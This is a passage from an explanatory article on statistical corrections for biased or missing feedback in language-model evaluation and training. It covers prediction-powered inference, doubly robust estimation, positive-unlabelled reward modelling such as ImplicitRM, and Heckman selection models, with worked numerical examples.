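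The correction removes the judge's bias on average, however large, but the precision of the result depends on the judge's accuracy. The 100 human labels alone give a standard error of 4.9 points. If people and the judge disagree on 15 of the 100 answers, the corrected estimate from a large log has a standard error of 3.7 points. If they disagree on 35, with the same totals of 73 and 62 approvals, the standard error is 5.8 points, so the developer would get a more precise estimate from the human labels alone.

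*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by multiplying the judge's verdicts by a weight λ wherever they appear in the formula. A weight of 1 gives the original correction, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and a suitable λ makes it no noisier than the estimate from human labels alone. With 35 disagreements, the best weight is about 0.24 and the standard error is 4.7 points, barely lower than without the judge.

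The possible benefit of the correction depends on R², the share of the variation in human judgements that the AI judge's verdicts explain. At best, the correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 − R²), so halving the standard error requires an R² of 0.75. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested AI judges against workers' ratings of AI responses and found an R² of at most 0.085, so the correction could reduce the standard error by at most 4.3%.

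If no judge is available, the developer can train a predictor on some of the labelled outputs, but needs to measure its errors on others. A flexible model could memorise the labels it trained on, which would make the residuals Y − f zero and the correction useless. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) divides the labelled data into parts and measures the errors on each part using a model trained on the others. Every label can then be used for both training and measuring errors, which gives more precise results than reserving some labels for training alone.

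All these methods need the labelled outputs to represent the rest. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) states that if the developer chooses at random which outputs people label, the other labels are MCAR. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that an older method, the Rogan–Gladen correction, can reuse human labels from an old model to correct a judge's verdicts on a new one if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both. The correction estimates how often the judge recognises good answers and how often it recognises bad ones, then solves for the true approval rate. But if the judge favours long answers and the new model writes longer ones, the old error rates no longer apply.

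The correction can make the estimate worse when users choose which answers to rate. Suppose a judge approves of 90% of the satisfactory answers in the running example and 40% of the unsatisfactory ones. It then approves of 750 of the 1,000 answers, or 75%, which is 5 points above the true rate of 70%. Among the 44 rated answers, it approves of 56% and users approve of 32%. The correction subtracts this 24-point difference from 75% and gives 51%, which is 19 points too low. The judge's error is larger on the rated answers because unsatisfactory answers, which it overrates, are overrepresented among them. A later section uses the judge's verdicts as a shadow variable, which can account for this kind of selection.

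### Doubly robust estimation

If the chance of labelling depends only on recorded information, weights can make the labelled outputs represent the rest. Dividing each residual by its labelling probability gives the doubly robust estimator,

(1/N) Σ [ m(Xᵢ) + Sᵢ · (Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ)) / e(Xᵢ) ].

Take one kind of output with true approval rate μ and true labelling probability e, and let m̂ and ê be the developer's estimates of them. The estimator's average for that kind is m̂ + (e/ê)(μ − m̂), so its error is

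(m̂ − μ)(1 − e/ê).

The first factor is zero if the prediction is right, and the second is zero if the labelling probability is right, so their product is zero if either is right. The table applies this to the coding and chat log, where the true approval rate is 62%. The developer has the right figures for coding answers but may be wrong about chat answers. The weighted estimates are self-normalised.

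| Predicted approval of chat | Assumed labelling of chat | Imputation | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (right) | 1% (right) | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| 70% (wrong) | 1% (right) | 74% | 62% | 62% |
| 50% (right) | 2% (wrong) | 62% | 67% | 62% |
| 70% (wrong) | 2% (wrong) | 74% | 67% | 68% |
| 70% (wrong) | 0.25% (wrong) | 74% | 54% | 26% |

When both the predictions and the estimated labelling rates are wrong, the doubly robust estimate can be worse than either simpler method. In the last row, the developer underestimates the labelling rate for chat by a factor of four, so each residual gets four times the weight it should. The formula therefore subtracts 80 points from a prediction that was only 20 points too high.

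Small errors in both estimates do little harm because they are multiplied together. If the prediction is off by 5 points and the ratio e/ê is off by 10%, the result is off by half a point. Statisticians can therefore use flexible machine-learning models for both estimates, even though the errors of such models shrink slowly as data grows.

Double robustness does not protect against labels that are missing not at random. In the running example, a model fitted to the ratings predicts 32% approval, so the residuals average zero and the estimate stays at 32%.

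### Ranking models from incomplete comparisons

*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* applies this estimator to leaderboards, which rank language models by people's choices between their answers. For each prompt, S_jk is 1 if somebody compared the answers of models j and k in that order, and 0 otherwise. The estimator uses one model to predict the outcome of each comparison, including ties, and another to predict the chance that the comparison took place.

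The developer then chooses what the ranking should measure, such as a model's average win rate against all the others or its Bradley–Terry score. The method, DMLRANK, first calculates this quantity from the predicted outcomes. It then takes the residual of each observed comparison, divides it by the comparison's probability of being observed, multiplies it by how much the chosen score would change if the predicted outcome changed slightly, and adds the result. The outcome model can also use an AI judge's prediction as an input, and can learn to ignore it if it does not help.

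Knowing the true labelling probabilities is enough to remove the bias that wrong predictions cause in average win rates, but not in Bradley–Terry scores. These scores depend on the log-odds, which are a nonlinear function of the predicted probability, so an error proportional to the square of the prediction error remains. The outcome model therefore has to be reasonably accurate even if the developer assigned the comparisons and knows every labelling probability.

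In simulations with 1,000 prompts, the correction reduced the error in average win rates from 0.38 to 0.15. Confidence intervals meant to contain all the true scores 95% of the time did so in 94% of runs with the correction and 17% without it. The uncorrected intervals are too narrow because they treat the predictions as known. With 3,000 prompts, their coverage was still only 15%. For Bradley–Terry scores, coverage was only 85% to 90% even with the correction. Adding simulated judges reduced the errors further, and more accurate judges helped more.

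The researchers also ranked 20 language models with 32,980 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. Corrected and uncorrected scores were similar, but the intervals around the uncorrected scores had almost no width. Since nobody knows the true ranking, this test cannot show which scores were more accurate. The paper acknowledges that the correction cannot remove bias caused by labels missing not at random, and that it becomes unstable when selection probabilities are very small.

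### Training on corrected AI labels

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use residuals to correct training instead of an average. Their first method, debiased DPO (DDPO), starts with the ordinary DPO loss on a large set of pairs that an AI judge has labelled. On a smaller set with both human and AI labels, it computes the loss under each and subtracts the average difference:

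loss on AI labels − average of w · (loss with AI label − loss with human label).

The difference is zero when the human and the judge agree. When they disagree, it equals the score gap in favour of the response the human chose, so subtracting it rewards the policy for widening that gap. Unlike in the ordinary DPO loss, this reward has no limit. A large network could in principle keep lowering the loss by widening the gap on a few disputed pairs, so the developer needs to stop training in time or otherwise restrict the policy.

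The weight w adjusts for human-labelled pairs that came from a different language model than the AI-labelled pairs. It is the product of two ratios, one for each response in the pair. Each ratio is the response's probability under the model that wrote the AI-labelled pairs, divided by its probability under the model that wrote the human-labelled pairs. These ratios can be very large for long texts. If both responses had a ratio of 17,000, like the 200-token answer in the previous section, w would be about 300 million.

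The second method, debiased identity preference optimization (DIPO), does not assume the Bradley–Terry model. It trains the policy to maximise the chance that people prefer its responses to those of the starting policy, with the usual penalty for moving too far. During training, the judge compares new responses from both policies, and DIPO subtracts the weighted gap between AI and human labels on the human-labelled pairs. It caps the weights to keep training stable. The method is doubly robust, in that one part of its error is the product of the error in the judge's preference probabilities and the error in the estimated probabilities of the human-labelled responses.

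To test both debiased methods, Xia and colleagues took complete sets of labels, flipped 40% at random to imitate a poor judge, and then restored the correct labels for a random 20% of pairs. They compared the methods with ordinary training on the same mixture of labels and with training on all the correct labels. The table shows win rates against the starting model for sentiment (writing positive film reviews) and against reference responses for the other tasks. Results for the last two tasks are from the lower of two settings for output randomness.

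| Task and method | Mixed labels, no correction | Corrected | All correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, DDPO | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summarization, DDPO | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, DDPO | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Sentiment, DIPO | 79.9% | 87.4% | 96.4% |
| Summarization, DIPO | 66.2% | 71.7% | 85.3% |
| Dialogue, DIPO | 57.2% | 60.3% | 64.8% |

DDPO recovered most of the performance lost to the wrong labels. DIPO recovered less, and on summarization it did worse than Sampled IPO, a simpler uncorrected method that scored 73.1%. The rows for DDPO and DIPO are not directly comparable because the two methods used different training procedures and sometimes different evaluators. Human annotators supplied the correct labels only for DDPO's summarization and dialogue tests, and language models supplied the rest.

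Random flips are also easier to correct than the errors of a real judge. They pull every preference towards 50% but leave the better response ahead on average, whereas a judge that favours long answers can put the worse response ahead. Xia and colleagues ran a harder dialogue test in which a small language model stood in for the judge and a larger one for the human. The two models agreed on 62% of pairs. DDPO raised the win rate from 72.3% to 79.1%. Training on all the larger model's labels gave 83.7%, so DDPO closed about 60% of the gap, compared with 92% in the dialogue test with random flips.

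The experiments include no model trained only on the correct 20% of labels, so they do not show how much the AI labels contributed. The human-labelled pairs were also chosen at random from the AI-labelled ones, so the true weight w in DDPO is 1, and the experiments do not test how well DDPO's weights handle pairs from another model.

### What AI judges miss

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) examined cases in which a user's feedback led to a better answer. They took responses to difficult prompts and had a language model insert an error into each, for example by changing a command that deletes inactive users' accounts into one that deletes every account. Two models, including the one that had inserted the errors, each revised every response once with simulated feedback explaining the error and once without it. They repeated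 the test with feedback from real conversations.

Feedback helped both revising models. The larger one fixed 95.6% of the inserted errors with feedback and 86.3% without it, and the smaller one fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without it. The researchers then selected the cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a strong AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which revision was better. The judge did not see the feedback and could call a tie.

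| Source of the problem | Model that revised the response | Cases | Judge preferred the fixed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors | Larger | 205 | 54.6% |
| Inserted errors | Smaller | 574 | 80.9% |
| Real conversations | Larger | 215 | 34% |
| Real conversations | Smaller | 274 | 54% |

When the judge compared an original response with a corrupted version that differed only in the error, it chose the original at least 96.6% of the time. After a full revision, the two responses differ in many other ways, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found signs that style has too much influence on the judge's choices.

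They also found that models tend to misjudge the problems they cannot fix without feedback. When the larger revising model judged the smaller one's revisions, it chose the fixed response 87.7% of the time for errors it could fix without feedback, and 72.2% of the time for errors it could fix only with feedback.

The figures for real conversations are less certain. An AI judge that was given the feedback decided whether each revision had fixed the problem. It agreed well with a human check on the inserted errors (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but poorly on the real conversations (0.24). Some of the apparent mistakes in the last two rows may therefore be the judge's errors about which response was fixed.

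These results suggest that a judge is least reliable as a substitute for a user when the user has information the judge lacks. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers have a fault that only the user would notice, and the judge approves all 1,000. Ratings from the users of 100 randomly chosen answers would reveal about ten faults, and the residual correction would lower the estimated approval rate to about 90%, which is the true rate. But the correction would not identify the other faulty answers, so training could not discourage them unless their text had something in common. If paid annotators supplied the ratings instead, they might miss the same faults as the judge, and the measured gap between human and AI verdicts would then be close to zero.

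## When silence may mean yes or no

The methods described so far need some record of disapproval, such as a thumbs-down. Much everyday behaviour leaves none. A user who copies a chatbot's answer into a document probably approved of it, but a user who doesn't copy it may have disliked it, or liked it and moved on. Researchers call such behaviour *implicit feedback*. The resulting data are *positive-unlabelled*, because they contain some confirmed approvals and no confirmed disapprovals.

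Developers want to use implicit feedback because explicit ratings are scarce. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that only 1–3% of users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They also point out that search engines have long learned from clicks, but many chat systems get barely any because users seldom follow the links in an answer.

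Let S = 1 if the user copies the answer. As before, e₁(X) is the chance that an answer of kind X gets a label if the user approves of it, which we can think of here as the readiness of satisfied users to act. If nobody copies an answer they dislike, the copy rate is the product of approval and readiness:

P(S = 1 | X) = P(Y = 1 | X) · e₁(X).

These labels are missing not at random, because disliked answers never get one. Suppose users copy 120 of 1,000 answers. Counting silence as dislike gives an estimated approval rate of 12%. Dividing each label by the overall labelling probability of 12% makes the 120 copied answers stand for all 1,000, which gives an estimated approval rate of 100%.

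Counting silence as dislike can also put answers in the wrong order. Suppose 90% of users like a careful explanation and 50% like a bare code snippet that answers the same question. If 10% of those who like the explanation copy it and 30% of those who like the snippet copy it, the copy rates are 9% and 15%, so a reward model trained on them would score the snippet higher. If both percentages were 20%, the copy rates would be 18% and 10%. The order would then be right, but the gap between the scores, in log-odds, would be 0.7 instead of the 2.2 given by the shares of users who like each answer.

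### One copy rate, many explanations

A copy rate of 12% could mean that 60% of users approved and 20% of those copied the answer, or that 20% approved and 60% of those copied it. Approval could be as low as 12%, if every satisfied user copies, or as high as 100%.

Economists studied this problem long before chatbots. For example, an analyst may know only whether a worker has a union job, which requires both that the worker wants one and that an employer offers it. *Partial observability in bivariate probit models* (Poirier, 1980) analyses a model of such cases. Each of two yes/no outcomes is yes when a hidden score is above zero. The score is the sum of the effects of recorded variables and a normally distributed error. The analyst sees only whether both outcomes are yes. The two errors may be correlated. In user feedback, this allows for an unrecorded enthusiasm that makes users more likely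 both to approve and to act. *Identification in multivariate partial observability probit* (Poirier, 2014) extends the idea to more than two outcomes.

According to the documentation for the statistics package Stata, a *bivariate probit with partial observability* is particularly difficult to estimate when both outcomes depend on the same variables, and the data may not determine its parameters at all. A developer who predicts both approval and readiness from the text of an answer is using the same variables for both. Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, likewise conclude that separating the two factors is "clearly impossible in general".

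### What can separate approval from readiness

The simplest solution is to measure readiness. A developer could ask 200 randomly chosen users whether they liked the answer they had just read. If 120 say yes and 24 of them had copied it, readiness is about 20%. The survey gives the approval rate for only those 200 answers, but the developer can use readiness to interpret later copy rates, as long as users' habits stay the same. Readiness probably differs between snippets and explanations, so each kind of answer needs its own figure.

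A variable that affects only one of the factors also helps. Suppose the developer shows a larger copy button to randomly chosen users, and the copy rate rises from 12% to 24%. The button doesn't change the answers, so readiness must have doubled. Readiness cannot exceed 100%, so it was at most 50% with the small button, and at least 24% of users must approve. This narrows the range of possible approval rates, but to find the exact rate the developer would need a button so prominent that every satisfied user pressed it, or an assumption about how readiness changes with button size. The next section discusses such variables, known as instruments.

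The last option is to assume a mathematical form for each factor. Furmańczyk and colleagues assume that approval and readiness to copy are both logistic functions of the recorded variables, with different coefficients. They prove that the copy rates then determine the two functions, but not which one is approval and which is readiness. To tell them apart, they assume that the coefficients for approval are larger in total size. This may be false for chatbots, since readiness to copy could vary more between code and conversation than approval does.

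The logistic form can also be wrong. Suppose copy rates rise as answers become more detailed and level off at 20%. A logistic approval curve that rises with detail must approach 100%, so the fitted model would imply that a fifth of satisfied users copy. If approval actually levels off at 60% and a third of satisfied users copy, the copy rates would be the same. The model would then fit perfectly but overstate approval of the most detailed answers by 40 points. *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* (2023), which uses the same model, lists this specific form as a limitation.

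### Learning from approvals and silence

If the developer knows the overall approval rate, q = P(Y = 1), there is a standard way to train on positive-unlabelled data. Let ℓ₊ be the loss on an output if we count it as approved, and ℓ₋ the loss if we count it as disapproved. With complete labels, the average loss would be

q · E[ℓ₊ | Y = 1] + (1 − q) · E[ℓ₋ | Y = 0].

The second term needs disliked outputs, which the log does not identify. But all the outputs together are a mixture of liked and disliked ones, so

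E[ℓ₋] = q · E[ℓ₋ | Y = 1] + (1 − q) · E[ℓ₋ | Y = 0].

We can solve this for the term we need and substitute it into the first formula. The average loss becomes

E[ℓ₋] + q · E[ℓ₊ − ℓ₋ | Y = 1].

The developer can compute E[ℓ₋] by counting every output as disliked. The other average is over all liked outputs, and the developer estimates it from the copied ones. This is valid if every liked output is equally likely to be copied, because the copied outputs are then a random sample of the liked ones. Researchers call this assumption *selected completely at random*, although the labels are still missing not at random.

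With q = 60%, the formula first counts all 1,000 answers in the log as disliked. For each of the 120 copied answers, it then adds five liked answers and removes five disliked ones, which leaves 600 liked and 400 disliked, matching q. If the developer had set q to 80%, the totals would have been 800 and 200. The method can therefore learn which answers people like, but the developer has to supply the overall approval rate.

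The formula fails when satisfied users copy some kinds of answer more readily than others. Suppose there are 500 code snippets and 500 explanations, and users like 60% of each. If they copy 30% of the snippets they like and 10% of the explanations they like, the log will show 90 copied snippets and 30 copied explanations. The formula counts each copy five times, so it estimates that users liked 450 snippets (90%) and 150 explanations (30%). A reward model trained on these estimates would score snippets about three points higher, although users like the two kinds equally.

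The developer also has to estimate q. A common method, from Elkan and Noto (2008), trains a classifier to predict the probability that users will copy an answer. Its average prediction on copied answers outside its training data estimates readiness, and dividing the copy rate by readiness gives q. This works only if people always approve of the kinds of answer that get copied. If they approve of them only 75% of the time, a true readiness of 20% is estimated as 15%, and the estimate of q rises from 60% to 80%.

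A flexible network can also keep lowering the total by making ℓ₋ on the copied answers very large, because the formula subtracts that loss. The implied loss on disliked answers then falls below zero, which is impossible for a real loss. Kiryo and colleagues proposed the usual remedy in 2017, replacing the implied loss with zero whenever it is negative.

### ImplicitRM

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang et al.) proposes ImplicitRM, a method meant to learn approval and readiness together when q is unknown. It sorts answers into four hidden groups. The table shows each group's size under the two explanations of a 12% copy rate, assuming readiness doesn't depend on approval.

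| Group | In the log | 60% approve, 20% ready to act | 20% approve, 60% ready to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked, user ready to act | Copied | 12% | 12% |
| Liked, user not ready | Not copied | 48% | 8% |
| Disliked, user ready to act | Not copied | 8% | 48% |
| Disliked, user not ready | Not copied | 32% | 32% |

One small network estimates approval and another estimates readiness, both from a language model's numerical summary of the prompt and response. At each training step, ImplicitRM uses the current estimates to calculate the probability that an uncopied answer belongs to each group. If the estimates are 60% for approval and 20% for readiness, the chance that an uncopied answer was liked is 48/88, or 55%. When training the approval network, ImplicitRM counts that answer as 55% liked and 45% disliked, and each copied answer as fully liked. It trains the readiness network in the same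 way, using a 9% chance that the user who didn't copy the answer was ready to act.

Wang and colleagues prove that the approval loss is unbiased if these group probabilities are correct. But a developer who knows the copy rate and the probability that an uncopied answer was liked can calculate the approval rate directly, as 12% + 88% × 55% ≈ 60%. The theorem therefore assumes that the developer already knows the approval rate, which the method is supposed to learn.

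Training cannot supply this knowledge, because the likelihood of the log depends only on the product of the two estimates. The update leaves estimates of 60% and 20% unchanged, whichever network holds which. If both start at 50%, they stay equal and settle at 34.6%, which gives the same product (0.346² ≈ 0.12). This example has only one kind of answer; with many kinds, the networks' structure and starting values also influence how they divide the copy rates. But the two networks have the same structure and their losses mirror each other, so nothing in the method determines which of them represents approval.

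ImplicitRM nevertheless did well in the experiments described earlier, in which Wang and colleagues also tested plain weighting. They split each collection's ratings at the median into good and bad, and simulated which good responses users would copy. The table again shows R² on the complete test labels. The best competing method was different for each collection.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
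|---|---|---|---|
| Silence counted as dislike | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Best competing method | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM with one part removed (better variant) | 0.244 | 0.446 | 0.685 |
| ImplicitRM with one part removed (worse variant) | 0.219 | 0.395 | 0.646 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

Plain weighting, by contrast, did worse than no correction on HelpSteer. ImplicitRM's advantage was greatest when feedback was scarce. On UltraFeedback, its lead over the uncorrected model was about 0.65 when users gave feedback on 10% of good responses and 0.10 when they gave feedback on 90%.

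The simulation did not test the harder part of the problem, which is separating approval from readiness when readiness varies with what a response says. The simulated users were always ready to act on a good response and ready half the time on a bad one. The researchers then hid good responses at random until the chosen share remained. This breaks the method's assumption that readiness is unrelated to approval, but it does no harm because the log does not record readiness to act on a bad response. More importantly, every good response had the same chance of feedback, whatever it said. The data therefore seem to satisfy the assumption of equal readiness, which Wang and colleagues say makes standard positive-unlabelled methods unsuitable. With equal readiness, the copy rate already ranks responses correctly, so a reward model can do well without separating approval from readiness.

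Two variants of ImplicitRM each have one part removed. The first assumes that users liked none of the uncopied responses, and the second freezes the estimate of readiness. The paper's text and table disagree about which results belong to which variant, but both variants scored much higher than the uncorrected model on all three collections. The first should have scored about the same as the uncorrected model, because its assumption makes the formula for the approval loss identical to that model's. Some of ImplicitRM's advantage therefore seems to come from something other than the correction, perhaps a difference in training settings. Wang and colleagues take the harm from freezing readiness as evidence that readiness varied between responses, but freezing it at the wrong value would also do harm.

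They also trained two language models using reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, and tested how safely the language models handled harmful requests. With Qwen2.5-7B, replacing the uncorrected reward model with ImplicitRM raised the safety score from 0.838 to 0.926 on HarmBench, from 0.901 to 0.971 on StrongReject and from 0.765 to 0.883 on WildGuardMix. The best competing scores were 0.906, 0.944 and 0.841. An AI judge gave these scores and counted refusals as safe, so a model that refused every request would have got a perfect score.

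In this collection, the "approval" ImplicitRM had to recover was a rating of how harmful a response was. Real users who ask for something harmful may well copy a response that provides it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats every copy as approval, and they leave accidental copies to future work. CausalRM, described earlier, includes a correction for mistaken feedback.

### Behaviour recorded alongside a judgement

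Chang and colleagues collected both real behaviour and stated preferences. They asked 59 paid workers to question language models about topics of their choice, and used webcams and tracking software to record where the workers looked and moved the mouse. After each of the 1,336 questions, the workers rated a single response or chose between two. Unlike copying, reading leaves some record whether or not people like the answer, and researchers can use the stated preferences to interpret that record.

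For the 695 questions with two responses, reward models given only the text predicted the worker's choice about 55% of the time. A model that also used reading time, mouse movements and similar measures was right 64% of the time. The 64% may be slightly too high, because the researchers used all the data, including the test comparisons, to choose the 50 most useful measures. Leaving out the mouse data reduced accuracy more than leaving out the gaze data. Mouse movements followed the eyes closely for long responses, which people had to scroll through, but only weakly for short ones.

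The researchers also used the predicted preferences to train eight language models with DPO. Response quality improved by an average of 0.35, compared with 0.12 when a text-only reward model supplied the preferences. Ordinary users may behave differently from these workers, who had to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic and knew they would have to judge every response.

### Omissions, other people's writing and unchecked verdicts

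The same problem occurs when a radiology report leaves something out. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) studies models that learn to write these reports from doctors' past reports. If a report doesn't mention an enlarged heart, the heart may be normal, or the doctor may have had more urgent things to write about. Two radiologists re-examined a set of images, and the researchers counted a finding as present if either radiologist thought it was at least probable. By that generous standard, the original reports had omitted 14 of 32 enlarged hearts, 21 of 55 partly collapsed lungs and 16 of 142 cases of fluid around the lungs.

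In their method, PU-DPO, another language model edits the model's report into two versions, one that mentions a finding and one that omits it. The version that matches the image is better. The researchers treat the finding as present if the doctor's report mentions it, and as unlabelled otherwise. PU-DPO then applies the positive-unlabelled formula to the DPO loss, with a separate q for each type of finding, such as a small amount of fluid on the left side.

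In a test with known labels, Kobayashi and colleagues deleted up to 30% of the true mentions at random and gave PU-DPO the correct q. With 30% deleted, PU-DPO still detected 76–77% of the findings, while ordinary DPO detected fewer as deletions increased. On 500 images labelled by a majority vote of five radiologists, PU-DPO generally recovered more of the findings omitted from the original reports than ordinary DPO did, though the researchers caution that the sample is too small to establish consistent improvements. PU-DPO did not help with enlarged hearts, where the mentioned and omitted cases looked different in a statistical test. This difference violates the assumption that every true case is equally likely to be mentioned.

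*Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to a different kind of unlabelled data. Its method, C-BPO, teaches a model one person's writing style by treating that person's past texts as liked and other people's texts as unlabelled. Counting the other texts as disliked would teach the model to avoid the ordinary good writing that everyone's texts share. The paper compares methods using ten measures of word overlap between the model's output and what the person actually wrote, across five tasks. KTO and BCO, two existing methods that count the other texts as disliked, scored below simple imitation of the person's own texts on most measures. C-BPO scored highest on nine of the ten. On one measure for product reviews, it scored 0.353, compared with 0.319 for imitation and 0.335 for the best competing method.

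The derivation fits this use only loosely. The other people's texts include none by the target person, so they are not literally a mixture of liked and disliked texts. Ma and colleagues argue that these texts mix shared and individual features, and they replace q with a coefficient for how much the people's preferences overlap. This may be a reasonable way to tune the method, but the loss is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased.

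In *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) use the idea to check AI judges. Their positives are comparisons in which a person has confirmed the judge's choice, and their unlabelled data are comparisons that nobody has checked. For each comparison, they compute the difference between the numerical summaries of the winning and losing responses. They then use partial optimal transport to match a fixed share of the unchecked differences to the most similar confirmed ones, and reverse the judge's choice where the match is weak. They set this share by measuring how often people agree with the judge on a sample.

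With Mistral as the judge, the method raised agreement with people by 8 to 26 percentage points across six types of question. With Qwen, the change ranged from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 6.9. A third judge, Llemma, gained about three points on two types of question and lost 12 on another. Zhang and colleagues motivate the method by noting that people tend to review fluent or important outputs, but their experiments chose the checked comparisons at random, so they did not test the method on that kind of selection.

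The results also depend on which model supplies the numerical summaries. On one benchmark, the judges' average agreement started at 69.4%, and the best of four models raised it to 73.9%. That model was a reward model, so some of the gain may come from the human preferences it had already learned. With another model's summaries, the method reversed all the judges' choices, which lowered agreement to 30.6%.

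## When labelling depends on the judgement itself

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons record disapproval as well as approval. Even so, the counts do not reveal the approval rate if satisfaction affects whether users press a button. Write q for the true approval rate. In the running example, the log determines only two products:

q · e₁ = 1.4% (thumbs-up) and (1 − q) · e₀ = 3.0% (thumbs-down).

The two equations have three unknowns. The four hypothetical chatbots compared earlier all satisfy both, including the one with 32% approval, whose users rate 4.4% of answers whether or not they approve of them. For any q between 1.4% and 97%, some pair of rating rates produces the same 14 thumbs-up, 30 thumbs-down and 956 unrated answers.

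### Why a better fit does not help

*Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008) proves the earlier claim that every MNAR model has a MAR counterpart with equal fit, and shows how to build it. In the running example, the true model predicts 32% approval among the 44 rated answers and 72% among the 956 unrated ones (686 approvals). No data bear on the 72%, which follows entirely from the assumed rating rates. Replacing it with 32% and leaving the rest of the model unchanged gives a new model that predicts exactly the same log, but with labels missing at random. The same method works for any MNAR model, and each has only one such counterpart.

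A statistical test may still favour an MNAR model over some particular MAR model. But the result depends on the form of the MNAR model, and the data can confirm only what that form implies about the recorded values.

Molenberghs and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a 1990 survey, taken a month before Slovenia voted on independence, that asked 2,074 people whether they favoured independence and whether they would vote. Many answered "don't know". The government would count abstentions as votes against, so the quantity of interest was the share who would turn out and vote yes. Nine models of the missing answers gave estimates between 74% and 89%. Four of them fitted the recorded answers perfectly but gave different predictions for the missing ones. Their MAR counterparts all gave an estimate of 89.2%, and the actual result was 88.5%.

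Molenberghs and colleagues see this as support for making MAR the main analysis. But this is only one survey, and only the vote could show which model was right. In the running example, the MAR answer is 32% when the truth is 70%. A developer who suspects that satisfaction affects labelling therefore needs information beyond the ratings.

### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman proposed the best-known model of such data in 1979. The standard application is to wages, which analysts observe only for people who have jobs. For ratings on a numerical scale, the model has two equations:

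S = 1 if g(W) + u > 0, and S = 0 otherwise;

Y = f(X) + ε, recorded only if S = 1.

Here f(X) is the average rating that an answer of kind X would get if everyone rated it, and g(W) is a score for how readily users rate, based on recorded facts W. The term u stands for unrecorded influences on whether a user rates, and ε stands for unrecorded influences on satisfaction. Heckman assumed that u and ε are jointly normal, with standard deviations 1 and σ and correlation ρ. If ρ is negative, the unrecorded influences that make users less satisfied also tend to make them more likely to rate.

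Under these assumptions, the average *recorded* rating is

f(X) + ρσ · λ, where λ = φ(g(W)) / Φ(g(W)).

Φ(g(W)) is the labelling probability, and φ is the height of the normal curve at the same point. λ, the inverse Mills ratio, is large when few users rate and approaches zero when nearly all do. Suppose the average over all users is 6 out of 10, with σ = 2 and ρ = −0.5. If 5% of users rate, λ is 2.06 and the average recorded rating is 3.9. If half of them rate, λ is 0.80 and the average recorded rating is 5.2.

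An analyst who sees both averages can solve for f and ρσ. If c stands for ρσ, the equations 3.9 = f + 2.06c and 5.2 = f + 0.80c give c ≈ −1 and f ≈ 6. Heckman's two-step method does this for many kinds of output at once. It first fits the labelling equation to every output, labelled or not, and calculates λ for each. It then regresses the recorded ratings on X and λ, and f(X) without the λ term is the corrected prediction. Analysts can also fit both equations jointly by maximum likelihood. For thumbs ratings, the second equation gets its own threshold. The result resembles the bivariate probit described earlier, except that the log also identifies some disapprovals.

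The calculation assumed that the two groups of users saw equally good answers. This is an example of the *exclusion restriction*, which requires something in W to change the chance of a rating without affecting the judgement. Economists call such a variable an *instrument*. Without one, the rating rate varies only with features that may also affect quality, and only the curvature of λ can distinguish the effect of selection from the effect of those features on quality. At the rating rates common for chatbots, λ has very little curvature. Between labelling probabilities of 1% and 5%, it stays within 0.01 of a straight line in g(W), so a linear effect of the same features on quality can look almost identical.

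Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured how much the instrument matters when neural networks make the predictions. He simulated outcomes with a noise standard deviation of 0.5, hid about half of them, and made the unrecorded influences on selection and outcome strongly correlated (ρ = 0.9). With an instrument, uncorrected networks were off by 0.441 on average and the two-step method by 0.002 in the region where few outcomes were visible. The two-step method's 90% prediction intervals contained the outcome 88.9% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the uncorrected networks.

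Howe also tried inverse-probability weighting, using the exact chance of observation given all the recorded variables. Its error was 0.678, worse than with no correction. The method gives the most weight to the observed outcomes that were least likely to be observed, and these have the most unusual unrecorded influences.

Without the instrument, the two-step method was off by 0.778, more than one and a half times the noise level. Fitting both equations at once gave an error of 0.582 and an estimated ρ of 0.14. The joint fit's intervals still contained the outcome 84.7% of the time, but only because they had become very wide. A developer who checked only the intervals' coverage would not notice the bias.

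These simulations favour the method because they drew the errors from the normal distribution it assumes. Real users may behave differently. Among outputs with the same recorded features, Heckman's model allows the chance of a rating to rise with satisfaction or fall with it, but not both. Morandi and Viswanathan, whose study of sparse feedback appears below, describe the users who rate as mostly either delighted or annoyed. No single value of ρ can represent a pattern in which both groups rate more often than indifferent users.

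A flexible reward model creates another problem because it can absorb the correction into f(X). In one of Howe's trial runs, fitting both equations together estimated ρ at 0.16 when its true value was 0.8. Holding ρ at zero for the first 100 of 1,500 training rounds solved this, but Howe recommends the two-step method as the default because it needs no such schedule.

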